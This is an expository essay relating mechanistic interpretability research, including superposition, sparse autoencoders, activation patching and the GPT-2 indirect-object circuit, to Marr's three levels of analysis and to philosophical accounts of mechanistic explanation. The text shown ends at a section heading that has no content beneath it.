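# Marr's levels and mechanistic explanation applied to neural networks

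## Circuits, features and the question of what they explain

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain trained neural networks by their internal parts and operations. They look for features, which are internal variables that track some property of the input, and for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together produce a given behaviour. They have found many of both, first in image classifiers and later in language models, but it's less clear what these findings explain. People who study minds and brains faced a similar problem earlier, and their work offers two tools: the three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr proposed for information-processing systems, and the philosophical literature on mechanistic explanation. Applying either one to a network requires some idea of what is inside it.

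### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. An image or a piece of text enters as numbers, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives by multiplying them, adding them up and applying a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The intermediate results are the network's activations, which change with every input. The multipliers are its weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs score well on some objective, and after that they stay fixed. Engineers choose the objective, the data and the layout of the layers, but they don't set the weights by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

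Most current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds its output back in. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then copies over some of their information. Researchers say the head "attends to" the tokens with the most weight. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies, so researchers can study each operation on its own. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token at a time and transform the information already there. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final token into a score, called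 a logit, for every token that might come next.

### Features and superposition

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, are a standard example of a feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons that respond to curved lines, each at its own orientation. If one rotates an image that makes one of these neurons fire, that neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts. The team also set weights by hand, based on its understanding of how the detectors work, and got similar behaviour. A feature can be a single neuron, as here, or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.

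An exact definition of a feature has been hard to find. In a 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah criticises two obvious candidates. Defining a feature as a property of the input that people can name rules out features that people don't understand. Counting any function of the input as a feature lets in arbitrary mixtures, such as a "car and cat detector". Barez and colleagues settle for a working definition in which a feature is a structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it.

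Some neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated features. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 spreads the signal from a car-detecting neuron over several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still separate the two signals.

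In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented all five at overlapping angles, which caused some interference. This shows that superposition occurs in toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons with several unrelated meanings can arise in other ways.

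If features do overlap like this, researchers need a way to pull them apart, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to reproduce the activations of the first by way of a wider layer, under a penalty that keeps most units in that layer at zero for any given input. It approximates the activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. One of those neurons responded to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team split the layer into 4,096 features and argued that a typical feature is much easier to interpret than a neuron. But the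 team chose the number of features, and other runs used from 512 to 131,072. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks really consist of features or features are a convenient description that researchers add afterwards.

### Circuits and how researchers test them

A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph, made up of components and the connections between them, that produces a behaviour. A simple example is the car detector in InceptionV1, whose weights connect it to window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and to wheel detectors in the lower part, so it responds when windows sit above wheels. The components in this circuit are features, but many studies of language models use whole attention heads, which gives a coarser description.

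Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablation, which means switching it off and seeing how the output changes. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, which can mislead because later layers may depend on its usual average value. Mean ablation substitutes that average. Suppose a head always passes on a name from the sentence. With its average output in place, later layers still receive the information that there is a name, but not which name. If the model now picks the wrong person, the head was supplying information needed for the right answer.

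*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as replacing an activation with the value it had on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum sentence again, but inserts the activation from the Eiffel Tower run at one layer and one token. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two cases. If nothing changes, the information was elsewhere.

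### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 generated sentences of this type, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. (The success rate depends on the measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model, presumably because it counts only the model's top prediction.)

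Three steps are enough to do the task: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, carry out these steps.

| Class of head | Number | Operation in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
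| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route, attending from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, pick up the signal from the second "John" and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend as the Name Movers do, but lower the score of the name |
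| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are out of action |

The team worked backwards from the output. Its main tool was path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output along one route but not the others. The replacement values came from sentences with three different names, so that no name repeats and the task has no answer. Three late heads directly raised the lead of "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, the team calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is better evidence than ablation alone, because it covers what the heads do as well as whether removing them hurts the model's performance.

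The S-Inhibition heads got an even closer look. They could be passing on the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John") or its location ("avoid the fourth word"), so the team patched in outputs from altered sentences in which one or both of these signals were wrong. A simple formula fits the results with an average error of 7% of the normal lead:

lead of the right name ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

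Position is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed. Identity follows the same rule for the identity signal, but is 0 when that signal concerns an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the measured lead was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The heads mainly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence, which is hard to guess from the three-step recipe.

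When the team replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with average values, the model kept 87% of its lead. But a circuit can score well on this measure while leaving out heads that matter. A smaller circuit, without the Backup and Negative heads, did at least as well, yet when the team knocked out all three Name Movers in the full model, the Backup heads took over and the lead fell by only 5%. The team therefore added a harder test, completeness, which requires that removing any set of heads from the circuit have the same effect as removing that set from the whole model. The circuit passed when the team removed heads at random or a class at a time, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09 logits, nearly the whole of the original lead.

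The explanation also has large gaps. The tests left the MLP layers running. In early trials, the model could still do the task when the team removed any single MLP layer except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. The team did not work out what these later layers contribute, and they could not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do.

The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on spotting a repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra mention of "John" did not have this effect. They conceded that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization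 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that few studies had tested a circuit on prompts unlike those used to find it.

Later work has corrected details of the original circuit but kept its outline. One of the two Negative Name Movers is now known as a copy-suppression head, a label that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) credits to McDougall and colleagues. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) studied the same task with sparse autoencoders and largely agreed with the original circuit, but found that the model handles "Mary and John" slightly differently from "John and Mary", two orders that the original account treats as one case.

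### Reverse engineering without a source

Mechanistic interpretability took its aim from software reverse engineering. A compiler turns source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that is very hard for people to read, and reverse engineers try to recover something readable from it. Olah's 2022 note proposes doing the same with neural networks. In this analogy, the weights correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and features to the variables stored there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

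The comparison gives a reason for optimism. Nobody could check a network's behaviour on every possible input, but people understand an operating system without doing that. They understand it through its code, which is far shorter than a list of everything it might do, and a network's weights are also a finite description. But a binary comes from source code, with variables and steps that made sense to the person who wrote it. In a network, Olah (2023) told an audience in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Training goes straight from an objective to a set of weights. Anyone who speaks of recovering the program assumes that there is one, or at least that the activations divide into pieces that people can understand separately. Olah accepts in his note that the method depends on such a division.

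The assumption is easy to miss in the indirect-object study because the result reads so much like a program. But Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because it has a simple algorithm, and one can write down its three steps without examining the model. From the model, they learned which heads matter, what many of those heads do, and how signals pass between them, but they did not explain the MLP layers. Does this description explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence, or does it list the parts involved?

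## Marr's three levels, stated exactly

David Marr had asked much the same thing about neurons. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum in which each of its large Purkinje cells can learn to recognise more than 200 patterns. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) recalled that the theory disappointed him, even assuming it was correct, because it didn't explain how to program a mechanical arm. He felt the same about recordings from single cells. Physiologists had found neurons that respond to hands, but nobody could use that discovery to build a hand detector. Marr concluded that neurophysiologists were describing the behaviour of cells without explaining it.

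Marr answered by separating the questions one can ask about any device that processes information. Marr (1976) listed four "nearly independent" levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reduced these to two parts, the theory of a computation (what a system computes and why) and the algorithms (how). Most people now use the three levels from *Vision*.

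| Level | Questions | Cash register | Fourier transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why is that the right thing to compute for the task? | Addition, because of what shoppers expect of a bill | The frequencies in a signal, for whatever task needs them |
| Algorithmic | Which representations does it use, and which steps transform them? | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | The fast Fourier transform, or an optical method |
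| Implementational | How does a physical device realise the representations and steps? | Gears or transistors | Digital memory and adders, or a laser and photographic plates |

### One transform, several algorithms

The Fourier transform takes a signal, such as a recorded sound, and gives the strength and phase of each frequency in it. For a signal of N samples, x₀ to x_(N−1), the definition is

Xₖ = Σₙ xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N)

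where the sum runs over all the samples and Xₖ describes frequency k. The formula fixes the right answer for every input, but there are several ways to get that answer. Working it out term by term takes about N² multiplications. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, splits the signal into its even-numbered and odd-numbered samples, transforms each half, combines the results, and treats the halves in the same way. The number of steps then grows as N log₂ N, so a million samples need roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. An optical method handles the whole signal at once. Laser light passes through a photographic plate that holds the signal, and a lens turns it into a pattern of the frequencies.

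These methods all carry out the same computation, and Marr thought that the choice between them depends on the available hardware. He also placed the difference between serial and parallel processing at the algorithmic level. This undercuts a common argument that a computer couldn't do what a brain does because brains work in parallel and computers in series. Progress at one level need not bring progress at another. Marr remarked that Winograd's discovery of a still faster algorithm shed no new light on the nature of Fourier analysis.

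### Why a cash register adds

The Fourier example has a clear "what" but not much of a "why", since people use the transform for many purposes. Marr used a supermarket cash register to show both. What it computes is addition, a function that takes a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to a single number, 7. But why should it add the prices instead of, say, multiplying them? Marr answered with four rules that shoppers would expect any way of combining prices to follow. If a ∘ b stands for the total price of two items, the rules are:

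1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as the item alone (a ∘ 0 = a).
2. The order of the goods doesn't affect the total (a ∘ b = b ∘ a).
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately doesn't affect the total ((a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c)).
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing (a ∘ −a = 0).

Multiplication fails the first rule, because an item bought together with nothing would be free. The four rules don't quite define addition, though Marr called it a mathematical theorem that they do. A register that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would obey all four rules but charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. One further condition would rule this out, for example that raising either price by one cent raises the total by one cent. The mistake could be found because Marr had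 written his constraints down.

The algorithmic level requires choosing a representation, which Marr defined as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. The choice affects which algorithms are practical. Adding from the right and carrying works well in decimal or binary, but arithmetic with Roman numerals is laborious.

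The same algorithm can also have different physical implementations. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm that the transistors in the cash register implement. Marr's more unusual example was a machine that Hillis and Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to run a standard tic-tac-toe algorithm that never loses.

### More than inputs and outputs

Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, argue that many commentators leave out half of what Marr meant by the computational level. These commentators take it to be a statement of a system's inputs and outputs. On that reading, it would only describe what needs explaining, and all the explanation would come from the lower levels. Marr's 1977 paper supports Shagrir and Bechtel. He wrote there that "take the opponent's king" states the goal of chess but hardly characterises the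 problem of achieving it.

Shagrir and Bechtel's main example is the theory of stereo vision that Marr developed with Tomaso Poggio. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two eyes, and the difference, called disparity, depends on the object's distance. To use disparity, the visual system must first match spots in the left image with the corresponding spots in the right. With four identical dots in each image, there are 16 possible pairs, and only four are correct. An input-output description would include only the two images and the correct pairs.

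Marr and Poggio specified the function by two conditions. Uniqueness requires each dot to match at most one dot in the other image, and continuity requires disparity to vary smoothly almost everywhere. Both conditions belong to the "what", while the "why" consists of facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and matter forms cohesive objects whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Without these facts, there would be no reason to prefer one set of matches to another.

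Shagrir and Bechtel then imagine a world of spiky objects, where disparity jumps almost everywhere. A brain there could try to compute the same function with the same neurons, but there would be no reason to expect the right matches. The difference between success and failure would lie entirely outside the brain, so a complete description of the brain's workings couldn't explain it. Marr similarly wrote near the end of *Vision* (1982) that nobody can understand stereo vision just by thinking about neurons.

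The same pattern appears outside perception. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, discuss a brain stem network that helps to control eye movements. It receives signals for the eye's velocity and integrates them, or adds them up over time, to produce signals for the eye's position. Integration suits the task because the change in the eye's position is the integral of its velocity, so the neurons' calculation preserves a relation between the things they represent. The relevant "environment" here is the eye, which is outside the network but inside the animal.

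Marr wrote that a computational theory could show that what a system computes is "optimal in some sense". But Shagrir and Bechtel think a rule of thumb can have a good "why" explanation if it exploits a real connection between a cue and an outcome, even when a better rule exists. They also think Marr relied too much on general knowledge to identify the relevant facts about the world, when finding them often takes experiments. For instance, Lee and Reddish showed that the rate at which the image of the water expands gives a diving gannet its time to impact, which few people would have guessed from general knowledge.

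### Why the levels are not sizes or degrees of detail

Marr's three levels all apply to the same device and don't rank things by size. In a hierarchy of size, the things at one level are parts of the things at the next, as molecules are parts of cells and cells are parts of organs. Philosophers who write about mechanisms usually mean this part-whole relation when they speak of levels. Marr's levels aren't related this way, since a transistor is part of a cash register but isn't part of addition. Bechtel and Shagrir therefore call them "levels of analysis". The weight of the whole register is an implementational fact about a large object, while a small adding circuit inside it has a computational description of its own.

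Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski (1988), in *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, turned this point into a criticism. They listed the nervous system's levels of organisation, from molecules through synapses, neurons and networks to whole systems, and observed that one can ask at every size what a structure does and what carries it out. An action potential, the electrical pulse that a neuron sends, is part of the implementation for someone who studies communication between neurons, but for someone who studies the movement of ions it is the result of a computation that combines many sources of information. So the brain has no single implementational level. This is a fair objection to anyone who equates implementation with neurons, but it doesn't undermine Marr's distinction, since one can ask all three kinds of question about a synapse as well as a brain.

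Marr's levels differ in what they describe, not in how much detail they give. Shagrir and Bechtel say that algorithmic and implementational descriptions are about the inner workings of a system, while a computational theory relates the system to its surroundings. A computational description can be precise, as the definition of the Fourier transform is, and an implementational one can be vague, such as "some neurons in the brain stem do it." Removing details from a wiring diagram produces a simpler wiring diagram, which still leaves out facts about the surroundings, such as the fact that matter is cohesive.

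### Loose coupling and the case for starting at the top

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". An algorithm has to suit both the task and the hardware, but there is a wide choice at each level. In his own work on stereo vision, for example, he and Poggio came to believe from experiments on human perception that the brain doesn't use the matching algorithm they had published in 1976, and they proposed another in 1979. They kept the same computational theory, with its conditions of uniqueness and continuity.

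Because the levels are only loosely coupled, some phenomena need explaining mainly at one level. The afterimage that follows a look at a bright bulb comes from the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Any explanation of the flipping must include a network with two stable states, but Marr thought few people would accept one that left out the drawing's two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

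Marr argued that the computational level should guide research because the computations behind perception depend more on the problem than on the hardware that solves it. He thought an algorithm is easier to understand when we know what problem it solves. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Aerodynamics explains the feathers, just as the mathematics of filtering explains why certain cells in the retina have circular receptive fields (the areas of the image that affect them). This advice assumes that the problem has a reasonably compact theory, which Marr called a Type 1 theory. He accepted in 1977 that some problems might not have one.

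### The dispute over independence

Churchland and colleagues accepted that a known algorithm is independent of hardware, in the sense that it can in principle run on different machines. They did not think it followed that anyone could discover which algorithm a brain uses without studying the brain. The space of possible algorithms is enormous, and knowledge of the task narrows it too little. Evolution modifies existing structures, so its solutions may look nothing like an engineer's. Animals also need answers quickly, which excludes many procedures that would eventually give the right result. They added that Marr's own choice of problems and algorithms drew heavily on neurobiology, despite his official doctrine.

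Marr had already granted part of this, since he said that hardware influences the choice of algorithm. The remaining disagreement is about where to begin. Defenders of his approach give the example of a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols, whose algorithm would be much easier to work out if you knew that it adds. Bechtel and Shagrir reply that finding out that it adds is the hard part. They think evidence should flow in both directions between levels. Facts about the environment limit which algorithms could work, facts about the components rule out others, and a known algorithm can lead researchers to features of the environment that they had missed. The description of the task may also change. Brain research after Marr showed that visual processing divides into two streams, one for identifying objects and another for locating them or acting on them, so "vision" had been a label for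 at least two tasks. The levels still remain distinct, because evidence about one question can help with another without answering it. Boone and Piccinini (2015), in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, are less accommodating. They want explanations of cognition to be mechanistic throughout, with no autonomous level above the mechanism.

Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, reviews how well the top-down strategy has worked. It succeeded in sound localisation, where Jeffress proposed in 1948 that animals could locate a sound by using delay lines to compare its arrival times at the two ears, long before there was experimental evidence of such circuits. It did badly on object recognition, where Marr's own proposals failed and learning from large datasets worked better. Neuroscientists also found grid cells, which fire when an animal is at regularly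 spaced places, without a theory of the task that predicted them. The last two cases are good evidence against always starting at the top, but weaker evidence against distinguishing the levels, because a researcher who starts with data can still ask what the system computes and why that works.

Pillow also complains that the levels sort research badly. A recurrent neural network, in which activity feeds back into the network, could count as a model at any of the three levels, depending on how one frames the problem. This ambiguity matters more when using the levels to classify research projects than when using them to ask questions about a particular system.

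Resource-rational analysis puts more pressure on the separation. Ordinary rational analysis predicts a system's behaviour from the best solution to the problem that shaped it. The resource-rational version, which Pillow cites from a 2015 paper by Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, takes limits on time, memory and computing power into account. Roughly, it looks for the procedure with the highest value of

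expected benefit of the answer − cost of computing it

Suppose that working through every outcome of a bet takes a minute and wins $10 on average, while imagining a few outcomes takes a second and wins $9.50. If a minute is worth $1, the quick method nets about $9.48 and the full one $9.00. But the time a method takes depends on the available steps and on the machine that runs them, so nobody can work out the best procedure from the task alone. One can still call this a "why" explanation by adding the machine's limits to the constraints. That keeps the distinction between the questions but gives up the idea that researchers can settle the top level first.

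### Learning and evolution as further levels

Nobody chose the algorithms in a brain or a trained neural network, unlike the algorithm in a cash register, and Marr's three questions don't cover how such algorithms arise. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, called this omission surprising and proposed five levels, which from the top are evolution, learning and development, computation, algorithms, and hardware.

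Poggio's argument was partly practical. Someone who knows how to train a machine to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without knowing which algorithm the machine ends up using. Someone who knew how to evolve learning machines could obtain one without understanding how it learns. Poggio noted that some researchers would accept an account of the learning as a complete explanation, but he thought full understanding requires all the levels. In the same note he dismissed deep learning networks as probably "just a distraction", yet they have become the clearest case of an ability that people can reproduce without understanding it.

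The proposal matters for these networks because their engineers know the training procedure and the weights, but usually don't know what algorithm the network runs and often can't state exactly what it computes. They could explain where an ability came from without being able to explain how the network exercises it.

Poggio printed two objections from colleagues alongside his proposal. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution is just another learning algorithm, and doubted that anyone could describe a system completely at the "learning" level, as one can at Marr's levels. Keith Nishihara suggested treating learning as a separate process with three levels of its own. Nishihara's suggestion seems better because it keeps the meaning of "level" fixed and separates the learning process from the system it produces, which are easy to confuse. GPT-2's training had an objective, an algorithm for adjusting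 the weights, and hardware to run on. The trained model has its own computation, algorithm and implementation. The two computational descriptions needn't match. For example, the trained model's computation might be described as identifying indirect objects, although the training objective only scored how well it predicted the next token.

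## What philosophers mean by a mechanistic explanation

Philosophers of science also distinguish between how an ability arose and how it works. Evolution explains why a worm backs away when something touches its head, while an account of its neurons and muscles explains how it does so. Philosophers call the second kind of account a mechanistic explanation, and they have spent about three decades working out what makes one good.

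Much of this work was a reaction to an older view, that scientists explain an event by deriving it from a law. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, give an example from cell chemistry. Cells use oxygen to store the energy from food in a molecule called ATP. A law might state that the ratio of oxygen used to ATP produced doesn't exceed one to three, but this would only summarise the cases. Biologists explain the ratio by describing the chain of reactions, in which the main ATP-making process occurs three times before the chain ends in water.

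### Parts, activities and organisation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to an end state. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do to bring about change. The definition requires both because a part has effects only through what it does. For example, an explanation of how penicillin cures pneumonia has to describe what the drug does as well as name it.

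Their main example is how a nerve cell's voltage changes. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. An arriving electrical pulse repels positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped section of a protein in the cell's membrane. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein then move into the pore, where their charges make the pore selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow in until the inside is about 50 millivolts positive. Each step produces the next. If a mechanism is drawn as A → B → C, the explanation consists of the activities that the arrows stand for, and it has a gap wherever nobody can name the specific activity.

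Bechtel and Abrahamsen similarly define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, the operations of those parts, and their organisation. The heart, for example, pumps blood because its chambers contract and relax while its valves stop blood from flowing backwards. The chambers and valves have to be in the right places and act at the right times. However, Bechtel and Abrahamsen object to talk of starting and end states because it encourages people to think of mechanisms as linear sequences, when most biological mechanisms respond continuously to the larger systems around them. A start-to-finish description suits a transformer predicting one token, but it suits a transformer writing a paragraph less well because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

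A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) points out that there is no mechanism of a worm, only mechanisms for the things it does. By the same reasoning, there is no mechanism of GPT-2, though there may be one for picking the right name at the end of a sentence.

A complete description of a network can therefore also fail to explain anything it does. Millière and Buckner (2024) observe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a language model could be written as a single enormous mathematical function. The formula would be exact, but it wouldn't identify the parts that matter for translating a sentence or doing a sum. They call it a fallacy to think that redescribing a model as "matrix multiplication" or "next-token prediction" settles what it can do.

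### Craver's test for whether a part belongs

Most parts of a worm have nothing to do with its backing away from a touch. In 2007 Craver proposed a test, which he called mutual manipulability, for picking out the ones that do. A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if:

1. it is part of the system;
2. some change to what the component does changes the behaviour; and
3. some change to the behaviour changes what the component does.

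Neuroscientists run experiments in both directions. They can silence a worm's touch-sensitive neuron and see whether the worm still backs away from a tap on the head, or they can tap the head and see whether the neuron fires.

Critics objected to the third condition because a behaviour consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the behaviour first and a part later. Tapping the head supplies the reflex's input, which affects the neuron and later the muscles, but it doesn't act on the reflex as a whole. Craver and colleagues accepted this and rewrote the test in terms of inputs and outputs. The new version has four conditions, and evidence from Wang and colleagues makes it possible to apply them to a Name Mover, an attention head that attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output.

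| Condition in the revised test | Evidence for a Name Mover head |
|---|---|
| Blocking the component's activity while supplying the input changes the output | Swapping in the head's direct contribution from a sentence with three different names causes a large drop in the lead of "Mary" |
| Stimulating the activity produces the output | The weights imply that, if the head attended fully to a name, it would nearly always promote that name |
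| Supplying the input sets off the activity, and the output follows | On the task's sentences, the Name Movers give "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention |
| The activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all these experiments | Roughly, though full attention is more than the heads usually give |

The evidence for the second condition is the weakest, because it comes from a calculation on the weights. A stricter experiment would force the head to attend to "John" while the model is running and test whether the model then becomes more likely to predict "John". Wang and colleagues found that the more a Name Mover attends to a name, the more it promotes that name, with a correlation above 0.81, but they did not force the attention.

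Craver and colleagues have a good reason for the matching condition. Brushing a worm's head makes a certain neuron fire faster, and overstimulating that neuron can kill it. But this doesn't show that the neuron's death has anything to do with brushing, because brushing never makes it fire that fast. The same caution applies to zero ablation, because the damage from zeroing an attention head's output may not reflect what the head normally does.

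Some components fail the test even though they are clearly part of the mechanism. If a surgeon removes one of a person's two kidneys, the other usually keeps the blood's concentration normal, so no one could tell from the operation that the missing kidney had been doing anything. The Backup heads give GPT-2 small similar redundancy. The large drop in the table appears because path patching leaves the other heads as they were, so the Backup heads can't take over. Wang and colleagues often had to remove other heads first to show that each head in the circuit matters. Removing each head then changed the lead by at least 1% of its original value.

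Craver and colleagues also mention the bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal axle in place. The bicycle won't work without it, but no one can move the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and the bracket doesn't change when someone pedals. A trained network's weights likewise stay fixed whatever the input, so an experimenter who only watches for changes during a run will miss them.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the revised test gives up the original's interesting aim, which was to capture how parts relate to a whole, and checks only whether something lies on the causal route from input to output. For example, tapping a worm on the head changes the input to its reflex, but changing the reflex itself would require rewiring the worm. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* makes much the same criticism. This limitation matters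 little for research on circuits, where people mainly want to know which components carry the signal from the sentence to the answer.

Baumgartner and Casini's other objection is more serious for circuits. The revised test can show that a component belongs to a mechanism, but not that it doesn't. Researchers who propose a circuit also make claims about what doesn't belong. Wang and colleagues, for example, excluded 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads from their indirect-object circuit. Craver's original proposal counted a component as irrelevant if manipulation failed in both directions, but the revised test has no such rule. Researchers therefore need some other argument for their exclusions, such as the completeness test, and the indirect-object circuit did badly on the hardest version of that test.

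### Sketches and how-possibly models

Scientists rarely have a full account of a mechanism. Machamer and colleagues use the term "mechanism sketch" for a description with gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill. They distinguish it from a schema, which leaves out details that scientists could supply.

Their history of protein synthesis shows the difference between an incomplete explanation and a wrong one. Cells build proteins by joining amino acids in a particular order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of where this happens and where the energy comes from, but it was a sketch because it had no step that put the amino acids in order. In 1954 James Watson adapted an idea from the physicist George Gamow and proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes, each of which fits a different amino acid. The holes would put the amino acids in order, so this was a how-possibly model.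 It described a process that could produce the result, but not the one cells use. Most known RNA turned out to be very similar in species with very different DNA, so it was unlikely to have the variety of holes that the model needed. In the how-actually account, a different molecule, messenger RNA, carries the order and matches it to the amino acids through weak chemical bonds.

The three-step recipe for the indirect-object task is a how-possibly model until someone looks inside the network. The experiments on attention heads are evidence that GPT-2 small actually does something like it. The explanation is still a sketch, because it leaves the MLP layers unexplained.

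A how-possibly model can be useful even if nobody believes it describes the real mechanism. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, discuss Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of token move around a grid until, say, a third of their neighbours are their own kind. The tokens end up segregated, which counts against the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice. Suzuki and Sugawara think language models can be used this way in linguistics. If a model learns a grammatical pattern without built-in rules, then such rules aren't necessary for learning it, though children may still have them.

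### Levels made of parts

The parts of a mechanism are often mechanisms themselves. The opening of a sodium channel is part of the mechanism that changes a nerve cell's voltage. That mechanism is part of the one by which cells signal to each other, which is part of most larger mechanisms in the brain. For Craver, one thing is at a lower level than another if it is one of the other's working parts. On this account, there is no fact about whether parts of unrelated mechanisms are on the same level.

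Machamer and colleagues say that mechanistic explanations "bottom out", meaning that they stop at whatever a field treats as unproblematic. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and chemical bonds and leave quantum mechanics to other fields. Neural network researchers usually stop at additions and multiplications.

A Name Mover head shows how Craver's levels differ from Marr's. The head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies. On Craver's scheme, both sets are one level below the head because they are its working parts. Going down a level on Marr's scheme means asking a different question about the same head. Moving GPT-2 from a graphics chip to a laptop changes the implementational description, but the head still has the same two sets of weights.

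The two schemes can still work together. In *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, Zednik reads Marr as an early mechanist whose levels are questions about a single mechanism: what it does and why, how it does it, and which parts perform each operation. Zednik holds that a mechanistic explanation has to answer all of them.

### The dispute over abstract explanations

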